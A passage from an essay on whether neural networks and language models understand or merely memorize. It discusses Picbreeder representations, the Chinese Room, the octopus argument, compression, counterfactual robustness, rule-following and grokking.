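Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight made the mouth taller or shorter, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that made no sense for a skull. The team chose which examples to print but also published all the others.

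Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a *fractured entangled representation*. The representation is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which the network stores each regularity once and can vary it separately. Kumar and colleagues compare the first kind to tangled code full of copied passages and the second to well-organized software.

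One objection is that the trained network may only look disorganized when its neurons are examined individually, because a tidy feature can be spread over many neurons. Kumar and colleagues therefore looked for tidier directions in activation space, and also changed many weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganized, and the Picbreeder network still produced meaningful variations. They found similar differences with two other Picbreeder images.

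The experiment shows that identical output doesn't guarantee similar internals, but its implications for understanding are less clear. Kumar and colleagues compare the Picbreeder network to someone who understands multiplication and the trained network to someone who has memorized the answers. However, the trained network isn't a lookup table, and the experiment didn't test generalization, because the network learned from the same pixels it had to reproduce. The stronger argument is that learning changes a network's weights, so a network should learn a second skull more easily if small changes to its weights produce different but recognizable skulls.

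Dr Benchmark can accept this argument, since the ability to learn is also an ability. The two networks give the same answers now but would probably give different answers after more training. Dr Decode would see a difference between them even if their weights never changed again.

It's also unclear how far the result extends to language models. Kumar and colleagues cite an old example from GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese each of the three times it was asked. This suggests that it didn't use one method of counting for everything, but three trials of each question are very little evidence. They acknowledge that such errors can disappear in larger models, but argue that the fractured structure could remain, as it does in the network that draws a perfect skull. If so, only examining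 the model's internals would reveal it.

Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly supported these arguments, though some of it comes from the same researchers. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides evidence for the argument about learning, finding that networks with unified internals are better at keeping old skills while they learn new ones. It also gives a reason for the Picbreeder network's tidy internals. Picbreeder favored networks in which small changes produce variations people find interesting, whereas gradient descent rewards only the right output.

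In *Are UFOs Real?*, which shares two authors with the original study, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) showed that gradient descent can produce tidier internals if the training rewards them. They added a second network that learns to reconstruct the main network's activations from a compressed version, and rewarded the main network for making this easy. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had more regular internals than one trained ordinarily, although the two pictures were nearly identical.

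They then tried the method on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often fit the training examples long before they can answer new ones. The typical network trained this way reached 99% accuracy on new examples in about a twelfth as many training steps as one trained with a standard penalty on large weights. That count leaves out the computation used to train the second network. Still, the result is better evidence than the pictures are that regular internals help a network find a general rule.

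Sheppard and colleagues mention Cammarata's 2026 suggestion that networks may be easier to read than the network trained to draw a skull makes them seem, but they reply that describing a network's internals is different from judging how good they are. A model could have one perfectly readable neuron for counting animals and another for counting pencils, and its grasp of counting would still be fractured.

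### Structures that sit idle

Any model-based account has to deal with the person who has Newton's law of gravitation in their head but keeps misapplying it.

Even when a probe seems to find the right structure in a network, that structure might have no effect, or might exist only in the probe. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that a probe could recover the moves of a board game from a network's activations, learn the rules itself, and work out a position that the network never represented. Researchers can guard against both problems by intervening on the network. For example, if we edit the state that seems to mark "these" as plural in "I ate these", and the model then becomes more likely to continue with "apple", it was using that state.

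Defenders of model-based accounts therefore require the structure to cause the behavior, but that still isn't quite enough. The person who misapplies Newton's law, for example by multiplying where they should divide, may still be using it. When Anthropic's researchers turned up the bridge feature, what Claude wrote changed enormously, but Claude made a false statement about itself. Beckmann and Queloz adopt a stricter condition from other philosophers, that a feature must help produce the system's reliable behavior concerning the thing it represents, in a way that explains why the system succeeds.

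The condition can't require success every time, because people still understand physics when they are tired and make mistakes. Block's notion of a capacity allows for this, since a capacity can survive when something interferes with its use. But it isn't always clear how much interference to allow. Beckmann and Queloz cite research that found a circuit in language models for judging whether an argument is logically valid. Other mechanisms respond to the argument's content and can override the circuit, so a model may reject a valid argument because it contains an absurd premise such as "all apples are vegetations". Whether the model understands validity then seems to depend partly on its performance, specifically on how often the circuit determines its answer.

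Chen and colleagues ask whether requiring a structure to affect behavior implicitly adopts part of the ability-based view. It does, and defenders of model-based accounts should admit it. If a structure counts only when it explains success, then understanding a subject requires some ability in it. Dr Decode will have to test behavior as well as look inside and, like Dr Benchmark, will have to decide which questions to ask and how many mistakes to allow.

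But Dr Decode hasn't conceded that ability is enough. Blockhead can converse, but it lacks any structure that would make it a case of understanding. That leaves a hybrid view, on which a system understands something if it has the relevant abilities because of the right internal structure. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode would now agree about the person who misapplies Newton's law, but they could still disagree about the network that learned to copy the skull. Dr Benchmark would give it credit for everything it can do, while Dr Decode would deny that it grasps the symmetry of the picture it draws.

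## The view that neither tests nor mechanisms are enough

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree that we can find out whether a system understands something by examining its answers or its computations. Some philosophers and linguists think we could know everything about both and still not know whether the system understands. Some of them think understanding also requires a link between the system's symbols and the things they stand for, and others think it requires conscious experience.

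### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument of this kind is in John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, but he has English instructions for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass him a story in Chinese about a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. They then ask, also in Chinese, whether the man ate the hamburger. Searle follows the instructions and passes back symbols that mean "no". With practice he gives answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't even know that the symbols tell a story.

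His target was "strong AI", the claim that a computer understands simply because it runs the right program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his argument roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
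3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version. Programs are purely formal, which means they operate on symbols by their shape, not their meaning. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things. Operating on symbols by shape isn't enough to produce contents, so running a program isn't enough to produce a mind.

Searle's objection applies to every program, so it goes further than the objection to Blockhead, which concerned only systems that look up prepared answers. Whether his instructions were an enormous list of replies or an elegant set of rules, he would still be matching symbols by their shapes.

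Many critics gave what Searle calls the *systems reply*, which holds that the whole system of man, instructions and notes understands Chinese. Searle is only one part of that system, as a processor is only one part of a computer. Searle answered that he could memorize the instructions and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

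But memorizing the instructions might put a second mind in Searle's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument for this by the philosopher Cole. If someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would describe whatever character the program creates, not Searle, so his failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that nobody understands it. This seems right, but it doesn't show that somebody does. The only evidence for a second mind is the program and its good answers, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough.

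David Chalmers parodied the general version of the argument by arguing that recipes are purely formal, form isn't enough to make something crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The parody works because carrying out a recipe is a physical process, and so is running a program. But Searle had already imagined a physical process that copies a brain. A man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, so that the water flows in the same pattern as the speaker's nerve signals. Searle thinks neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because they copy only the pattern and lack the brain's power to produce understanding. He doesn't describe this power in much detail, which makes it hard to check whether a computer has it.

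Other critics conceded that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, and proposed putting it in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied that the camera would only send him more symbols, and he wouldn't know where they came from. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that this shows only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong link to the world, and that some other link might still work.

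### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) applies a similar worry to language models. It defines meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding e means working out i, which usually concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants you to open.

Bender and Koller imagine two people, A and B, who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and impersonates B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply like that to similar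 messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

They argue that a model trained only on text is given expressions but not what people use them to communicate. If text doesn't contain enough information to work out the connection between the two, more text won't help.

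Searle assumed that the answers from his room were perfect, whereas Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail a sensitive enough test. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current language models give sensible advice about bears. This counts against the prediction, but not conclusively, because developers now also train many models on pictures and human feedback, and Bender and Koller accept that these could teach a model some meaning.

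They make a similar concession about programming languages. A model trained on Java code could perhaps learn what the programs do if the code included unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, and if its developers had equipped it to recognize the tests. This doesn't extend easily to learning what "coconut" means, because a coconut, unlike a program's output, can't appear in the text.

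### Meaning from the relations between concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that the octopus argument assumes what it needs to prove, that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Perpetual motion machine" means something although no such machine could exist. Everyone learned what a postage stamp is without considering all the forms one could take, such as a glass stamp, a stamp larger than a house, or a scent that ants might use. Something is a stamp, roughly, because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter.

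On this view, called *conceptual role* theory, a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. Most people can't say what force or mass is, but they can think about f = ma, which relates force to mass and acceleration. A model can learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, just as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes them. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that a model trained on text recovers much of the geometry of color, such as which colors are close to each other. Given a few examples linking words to actual colors, large models can match the remaining words to their colors.

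The octopus would then have part of the concept of a coconut, but not the part about how coconuts look. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to people who knew about water before anyone discovered that it was H₂O.

Relations between concepts can't fully determine meaning, though. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, just like ours except that its rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ, that looks and behaves like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have connected "water" with rain, thirst and washing in the same ways. Yet the word would have referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they allow that reference is one part of the meaning of some words, but their account doesn't explain how a language model could acquire that part.

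### Meaning from a word's history

One answer is that a model's words get their reference from ours. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, 2023) imagines a logic student, Luke, who texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel proved it, and Luke's only information about Peano is one false sentence he has just read. Luke has still said something false about Peano, because his use of the name goes back through other speakers to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone, because the ants have no such link to him.

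Like Luke, a language model learned the name from people who used it to refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think the crucial question is whether the model belongs to our linguistic community, and they leave it open. Membership might require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that words can refer without any such intention. If a page of a biography blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. A new sentence needs more than copied words to be meaningful. If a program that picks words at random happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. A language model is different because it produces intelligible text as a result of training on intelligible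 text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Invented names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe the person under a made-up name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Reign of Terror and died in the reaction against it. The description is recognizably of Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him by that name. Lederman and Mahowald count such cases as evidence that models have intentions, at least for anyone who thinks a system has intentions when attributing them to it explains its behavior well.

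These arguments respond to the claim that words from a text-trained system can't be about anything. They don't show that the system understands the words, because they require so little for words to refer. A photocopier's output can refer to Shakespeare though the machine understands nothing about him, and Luke can refer to Peano while understanding very little about him.

### Conscious experience

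Searle later tied understanding to consciousness, and other philosophers have argued for the connection directly. A person who sees no color can believe that ripe tomatoes are red without fully grasping it. David Bourget (2015) argues in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* that this person lacks conscious experience of color, not an ability to draw inferences.

*Cognitive phenomenology* presents a debate over another argument, which compares two people listening to the same speech when only one knows the language. Their experiences differ, and the difference seems to include what the speaker means. Opponents reply that the difference may be in sound, because the person who understands hears pauses and rhythms that the other misses. Even if understanding has its own feeling, that feeling is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Chen and colleagues note that people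 often feel they understand something when they don't.

They also suggest that experience may be necessary only as a cause of understanding. Perhaps a teenager has to fall in love to form an accurate idea of love, but the understanding is then the idea, not the feeling. Requiring experience is plausible for love, grief and color, but much less so for addition. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates *functional* understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the experiential kind that people have, and credits language models only with functional abilities.

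### Why memorization is a separate issue

Suppose the instructions in Searle's room compute d = ½gt² in Chinese numerals. Searle could return the right distance for any time without knowing that the symbols were about falling. If someone replaced the formula with LOOK-UP's list, he would look up the distance instead of calculating it, and would know just as little about what the symbols meant. Proof that a network follows a perfect rule therefore wouldn't persuade Searle that it understands.

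A requirement about history could even favor LOOK-UP's list over EQUATION's formula. Chen and colleagues point out that if the list's entries are real measurements, they come from particular objects falling through real air. If a program for generating random formulas happened to produce EQUATION's formula, it would still work for new times, but its connection to falling objects would be as accidental as the ants' connection to Peano. This wouldn't mean that LOOK-UP understood gravity, because Chen and colleagues treat history as a requirement on top of ability or structure, and the list might be about only the falls that someone measured.

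So a system can memorize sentences that mean something, and it can compute answers that, on these views, mean nothing to it.

### What mechanistic evidence could change

Mechanistic evidence bears on some of the premises in these arguments and not on others.

| Premise | Could a mechanistic finding bear on it? |
|---|---|
| Running a program isn't enough to produce meaning | No. Searle rejects even a copy of a Chinese speaker's nerve signals. |
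| Text alone can't teach a model how words relate to the world | Partly. It could show what a model learned from text, but not whether that counts as meaning. |
| Meaning depends on relations between concepts | Not on the theory itself. If the theory is true, it could show which meanings a model has. |
| A name refers to someone because of its history | No. The history lies outside the network. |
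| Understanding requires conscious experience | No, and no accepted measure of experience exists to connect the two. |

*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) makes a philosophical argument that nobody can learn a language from text alone. It also argues that understanding requires abstract representations of concepts and their relations, which current models "evidently" lack. Researchers can test that last claim, and Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is evidence against it. Piantadosi and Hill go further, arguing that a model's training data and design can't settle which meanings it has, and that researchers must examine how its internal states relate to each other.

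No such examination could reveal a difference that lies entirely in the past. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. It has never met another person, Alex B., but conversations with Alex B. would have left it in exactly the same state. If we think the system understands only Alex, we can't be basing that on anything inside it, and we would have to check the records of its conversations.

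Experience is a different problem because there is no record to check. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) says that its results could arguably count as evidence of *access* consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report. The results don't directly address *phenomenal* consciousness, or what having an experience feels like, which Bourget thinks is necessary for grasping a fact.

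## Three criteria: compression, counterfactual robustness and systematic rule use

Mechanistic evidence can reveal a system's structure, though it may not reveal experiences, and Dr Decode still has to say which structures count as understanding. The three usual proposals are that the system has compressed what it has learned, that its answers stay correct when the situation changes, or that it applies one rule to every case. EQUATION meets all three criteria, but they are not equivalent, because other systems meet one and fail another.

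### Compression

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow graduate student who memorized an entire proof to write it out quickly in a logic exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost. An experienced logician wouldn't know the proof word for word, but could reconstruct it from its strategy and the rules of the system. Wilkenfeld thinks understanding is this ability to reconstruct a lot of information from a little.

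On his definition, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. What counts as useful depends on the context. For example, knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses earns a student no credit in a logic exam.

To make "shorter" precise, Wilkenfeld uses *minimum description length*, a measure from information theory. It counts the bits it takes to write down some data in two parts:

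L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model M, which states a general pattern. L(D|M) is the number of bits needed to describe the data D given the model. These bits cover whatever the pattern leaves out. The model compresses the data if L(M) + L(D|M) is smaller than L(D), the number of bits needed to write the data out directly.

Suppose we time 1,000 falls of up to ten meters and record each distance to the nearest centimeter. There are about a thousand possible distances, so each one takes 10 bits and the whole list takes 10,000. Suppose also that a program for d = ½gt² takes 300 bits and its predictions are wrong by a few centimeters at most. If there are eight possible corrections, each takes 3 bits, so the program and corrections together take 300 + 3,000 = 3,300 bits. (Both counts leave out the times, which we can assume the recipient already has.) LOOK-UP's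 list needs no corrections, but it takes the full 10,000 bits, so it saves nothing.

An outcome to which a model assigns probability P takes −log₂ P bits to encode. The right answer takes one bit if the model gave it a 50% chance, and about ten bits if the chance was one in a thousand. L(D|M) is the sum of these lengths, so researchers can calculate it from a network's output.

L(M) is much harder to find. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training photographs, each with one of ten labels, and writing down those labels takes about 166,000 bits. The small network that Zhang and colleagues trained has 1.6 million weights, which take about 13 million bits to write down even at 8 bits each. On a naive count, then, the network compresses nothing, although it does well on new photographs. Researchers therefore look for a shorter description of the same network, for example by rounding its weights or removing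 those that make no difference. This gives only an upper limit on L(M), because a still shorter description may exist. Such estimates can still be informative. Beckmann and Queloz report that they typically fall when a network goes from memorizing its training data to generalizing.

Random labels almost certainly have no short description, so a network that has fitted all of them must hold at least about 166,000 bits of information about them in its weights.

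Finding stored answers in a network doesn't rule out that it also has a compressed version of them. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart but can also work out any entry by repeated addition.

### The zip file objection

A zip program makes a file smaller by finding repeated strings and giving common symbols shorter codes. It would shrink LOOK-UP's list if the list had enough repeated digits, but nobody would say the compressed file understands falling objects.

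Wilkenfeld replies that his account is about people. A computer might store a proof by recording patterns in its symbols, but a person could hardly remember one that way, and the kinds of compression people find useful mostly do bring understanding. This may be a fair defense of his account, but it doesn't help with neural networks, which could compress their data in ways that no person would. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also doubt that zipping a file generally adds to anyone's understanding. They say that explanations are the compressions that help us understand. That is reasonable, but it can't tell us what understanding is.

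*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives a better answer by asking which regularities the compression exploits. The astronomer Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by rewriting them in shorthand. But only Kepler's laws help predict where Venus will be next month, because they capture regularities in how planets move, while shorthand captures regularities in how Brahe wrote. If Brahe had used a different notation, the stenographer would have needed a new shorthand, but Kepler's laws would have stayed the same.

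Queloz and Beckmann think a zip program is sensitive to some structure. Researchers have turned a file compressor into a crude predictor and used it to generate data. The output was noisy because the program had picked up only which strings recur and which symbols are common. Queloz and Beckmann also point out that patterns in language can be deep. A model that captures English grammar has found much more structure than one that counts short sequences of words, even if neither has learned anything about the world outside the text.

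For Queloz and Beckmann, understanding is having a model of how a subject's parts are related, and compression is a by-product of having one. This explains why a zip file can compress data without understanding it, but it also means that counting bits can't settle whether a network understands something. Two networks could have equally short descriptions, one because it had found a law and the other because it had found a compact notation. To tell them apart, researchers would have to work out what each network computes or test it on new cases.

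New cases matter even when the compression exploits the right subject. Wilkenfeld discusses 22 data points that come from a quadratic curve plus random errors. A tenth-degree polynomial can also follow the errors, and he accepts that it could take less space than the quadratic plus a list of the errors. He admits that on his account the polynomial would then give a better understanding of those points alone, but the quadratic would better show how they fit into the wider world, because it predicts future points more accurately. For a network, this is a reason to calculate L(D|M) on examples outside the training data.

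Shortening a model can also be counterproductive, because the data may then take longer to describe. In elementary logic, connectives such as "and", "or" and "not" can all be defined using a single one, written ↑, where A ↑ B means "not both A and B". This makes the list of basic symbols as short as possible, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and more complicated statements soon become unreadable. Queloz and Beckmann describe this as lowering L(M) while raising L(D|M). The longer list is better for everyday reasoning, although discovering that one connective is enough did advance our understanding of logic itself.

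### Counterfactual robustness

EQUATION's formula also gives the distance an object would fall on the Moon. The philosopher James Woodward made this kind of information the basis of a theory of explanation. In his view, as Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, sets it out, an explanation has to answer "what if things had been different" questions. His main example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

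E = λ / (2πε₀r)

Here λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire, and ε₀ is a constant. According to the formula, the field would halve if we moved twice as far away and double if the wire carried twice the charge. We can also use the law behind the formula to work out what would happen if someone bent the wire into a circle. It makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron, so a good explanation leaves the metal out.

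A variable can predict an outcome without causing it. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but turning the dial by hand won't cause one. Woodward therefore considers only changes produced by an *intervention*. Roughly, an intervention on X changes X by some process that can affect Y only through X and that isn't correlated with Y's other causes. A relationship is *invariant* if it continues to hold under some range of interventions.

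Almost any relationship holds under changes that are irrelevant to it. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true when the weather changes, but would become false if I added a penny. Similarly, a test that varies only the color of a falling object can't show that a system would handle a change in gravity.

Invariance usually has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a spring, which pulls back in proportion to how far we stretch it, until it breaks. EQUATION's formula holds for any time and any strength of gravity but fails for a feather in air. A heuristic may also be correct within some range, so on this criterion it differs from a general law mostly in how wide that range is.

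Woodward was writing about explanation, but Chen and colleagues use his questions to say what it means to "grasp" how things are connected. A network meets this criterion if, over a specified range of changes to a situation, it gives the answers that would be correct after each change. The two ways to test this show different things.

**Changing the input** means describing a different situation and asking about it. We might tell a system that gravity is a sixth as strong and ask how far a hammer falls in two seconds. This behavioral test is similar to asking Hills's hammer question about another planet. It can expose a system that relies on something like the barometer, such as the language model that Shaib and colleagues found was relying on sentence patterns.

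A large enough table will pass, though. We could give LOOK-UP an entry for each combination of 1,000 times and 100 strengths of gravity, which makes 100,000 entries. Adding 100 starting speeds brings the total to 10 million. The table then already contains the answer to a question about an imaginary planet. Block's machine has sensible replies to every "what if" question that anyone could type in an hour. The test can therefore rule out a table only if the table would have to be impossibly large.

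**Changing an internal state** means altering something inside the system while keeping the input question the same. We can then ask Woodward's question about the system itself: what would it have answered if this state had been different? EQUATION passes this test and LOOK-UP fails it, because only EQUATION has a stored value of g that affects every answer.

But a table could also pass this test if it had a page for each strength of gravity and an internal setting that selected the page. Changing the setting from Earth to the Moon would change every answer at once, just as it does in EQUATION. This would show that the system uses the setting, but not that it calculates anything from it. To check for calculation, we could choose a strength of gravity between two pages. EQUATION would still give the right distance, whereas the table would have no answer or would use the wrong page. Its builder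 could keep adding pages, but the table would keep growing, and we could again distinguish it from EQUATION by counting the bits each requires.

Researchers can run a similar test on a network by setting its activations to values between those that normally occur. If the answers change smoothly and correctly, that is good evidence of a calculation. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because the artificial activations might disrupt a real calculation.

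Woodward's conditions also explain why a successful intervention can mislead. When researchers copy a component's activations from "The capital of France is" into a run about Germany, they want to change only which country the network represents. But the copied activations may also carry other information that makes "Paris" more likely by another route. If they do, the shift in the answer doesn't show that changing the country caused it.

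### Systematic rule use

People who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this observation famous in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They call a person's abilities *systematic* when the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand certain others.

They contrast this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. Someone could learn from the book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers who can say one can say the other, and Fodor and Pylyshyn think this is because sentences have reusable parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and "loves" goes between two noun phrases, anyone who has mastered the pattern can build both "John loves the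 girl" and "The girl loves John". They argue that thoughts must have reusable parts too, since nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John.

Vocabulary is different, because a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". The phrase book is therefore a good description of how we learn individual words, and it is reasonable to demand systematicity only where there is a rule.

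Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing against *connectionism*, which explains the mind as a network of simple units. According to *Systematicity redux*, they posed a dilemma in which connectionists either fail to explain systematic thought or explain it with a network that implements a language-like system of symbols, and so offer no alternative to such a system. The second outcome would be a problem for a connectionist theory of the mind, but a good result for someone who wants to know whether a network uses a rule.

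A phrase book could include both sentences about John and the girl, so getting both right isn't enough to show that the two abilities are connected. One way to check is to teach a network a new name only as the subject of sentences, and then see whether it can handle the name as an object. Another is ablation, which means disabling part of the network. Tearing a page out of a phrase book removes only the sentences on that page, but damaging a circuit that combines any subject with any verb and object should make the network worse at many sentences at once. Researchers would also have to check that they hadn't damaged something more general, such as the network's ability to produce words at all.

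A pocket calculator uses rules systematically, applying the same procedure to any numbers that fit on its display, but few people would say that it understands arithmetic. A system can also apply the wrong rule systematically. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will calculate 52 − 38 as 26 instead of 14, and will make the same kind of mistake on many other problems. Queloz and Beckmann regard patterned errors as a sign of understanding, because such errors reflect the limits of a person's model of the subject. The child has at least worked out that subtraction goes column by column, but we would also want correct answers.

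### Following a rule and conforming to it

A falling hammer conforms to d = ½gt² but doesn't follow it, since nothing in the hammer calculates how far to fall. EQUATION follows the formula in the sense that it calculates its answers with it. A student who copies correct answers from a neighbor conforms to the rules of arithmetic without following them on that occasion.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction between explanations of a network. An explanation is *behaviorally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Suppose a network answers "2" when asked for 9 + 5 on a twelve-hour clock. It might add the numbers to get 14 and then subtract 12, or it might start at 9 and move forward five places, going from 12 back to 1. Both procedures always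 give the right answer, but only the first includes 14 as an intermediate step. If researchers find an internal state that stands for 14, and changing it to 15 makes the network answer "3", they have evidence that the network follows the first procedure.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A skeptic asks how you know that by "plus" you have always meant addition, and not another function, *quus*:

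x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All your past answers fit both functions. You might reply that you learned to add by counting two heaps of objects together, but the skeptic can ask the same question about what you meant by "count". The skeptic concludes, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, that no fact about a speaker's behavior, mind or social life determines what the speaker means. Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, not as his own view.

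One possible reply to the skeptic is to look inside the machine. A machine that computes quus needs some way of detecting numbers of 57 or more and switching to 5. If we examine an adding machine completely and find no such mechanism, we can predict that it will answer 125.

Kripke rejected the suggestion that a machine could settle the matter. If "machine" means a program on paper, the skeptic can reinterpret the program's symbols just as easily as the word "plus". If it means a physical object, that object can handle only numbers up to some size, and infinitely many functions agree up to that size and differ beyond it. Physical machines also break down. When a worn gear makes an adding machine print the wrong sum, we call it a malfunction because we know what the designer wanted. Someone who had wanted a machine that printed exactly those numbers would say it was working correctly. The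 machine alone therefore doesn't determine which function it is supposed to compute.

The point about size doesn't matter for every task. Adding on a twelve-hour clock involves only 144 questions, and we can test a network on all of them, so there is no untested case where it might turn out to compute something like quus. For ordinary addition, we could say that the relevant function is the one the machine would compute if it had more memory. This is a version of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* calls *dispositionalism*, the view that what someone is disposed to do fixes what they mean. It works fairly well for a conventional computer, because we can add memory without changing the program. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that it works less well for a neural network. Adding units changes how the network is connected, so it's less clear that the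 larger network would still follow the same rule. A language model that writes out its working is an intermediate case, because the text adds memory without changing the weights, but the model can use only a limited amount of text.

The problem of malfunction is harder. Beckmann and Queloz argue that training gives a network's internal states their function. On this view, a network trained on correct sums has gone wrong if it answers 5 to 68 + 57. But if the training examples included no number above 56, training rewarded plus and quus equally. We could still say that the developers wanted addition, but then, as Kripke said, we would be relying on something outside the machine. Other philosophers hold that facts about meaning don't reduce to facts of any other kind, but even if they are right, this gives researchers nothing to look for in a network.

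Another suggestion is that plus is simpler than quus. Wilkenfeld says his account doesn't solve Kripke's problem, and one difficulty with using it to do so is that the length of an explanation depends on the background theory in which it is written, according to *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025). The paper also lists other measures of simplicity, such as the number of things an explanation assumes, which can rank explanations differently. Wilkenfeld notes that the choice of language matters little when the data are rich enough, but the skeptic deliberately picks cases for which there are no data. Simplicity gives us a good reason to expect 125, but it doesn't make 125 the answer the system was supposed to give.

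The dispute about memorization is over which procedure produces a network's answers to the inputs it can take, and researchers can learn this from the mechanism. Kripke seems to be right that an inner mechanism doesn't determine what a system ought to answer, but settling the dispute doesn't require that. If researchers found a network that computed quus, it would be following a peculiar rule rather than looking up its answers.

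### Four systems compared

The table below applies the criteria to four systems that predict how far things fall: a list of measured distances, a zip file of that list, a set of heuristics, and the formula d = ½gt². The heuristics might include "doubling the time roughly quadruples the distance" and "an object falls about a meter in the first half-second". The set of heuristics is the hardest to judge. It may do as well as the formula on common questions, and adding more heuristics extends the range of questions it covers, but each addition makes the set longer.

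| System | Compression | Change the question | Change an internal state | Systematic rule use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | None | Correct only for cases on the list | Editing one entry changes one answer | No |
| Zip file of the table | Yes, by exploiting repetition in the text | Same as the table, once unzipped | An edit can garble entries in ways unrelated to gravity | Uniform rule for unpacking text, but no rule about falling |
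| Set of heuristics | Some | Roughly correct within each heuristic's range | Editing one heuristic changes only the cases it covers | Only within each heuristic's range |
| General formula | Yes, by exploiting how objects fall | Correct for any time or gravity if air resistance is negligible | Editing g changes every distance in proportion | Yes |

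## Modular addition: a dispute the mechanism settled

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining a trained network's internals in small networks that do modular addition, the arithmetic in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock.

### Late generalization

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill in missing entries in tables like the addition table. They wrote each number as a separate symbol, so the input contained no information that 5 comes after 4, or even that the symbols stood for numbers. One task was division modulo 97, which Sheppard and colleagues later used to test their tidier networks. The network trained on half of the table and learned to answer almost all of that half correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half for 100,000 steps, then began to improve, and was almost perfect after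 nearly a million.

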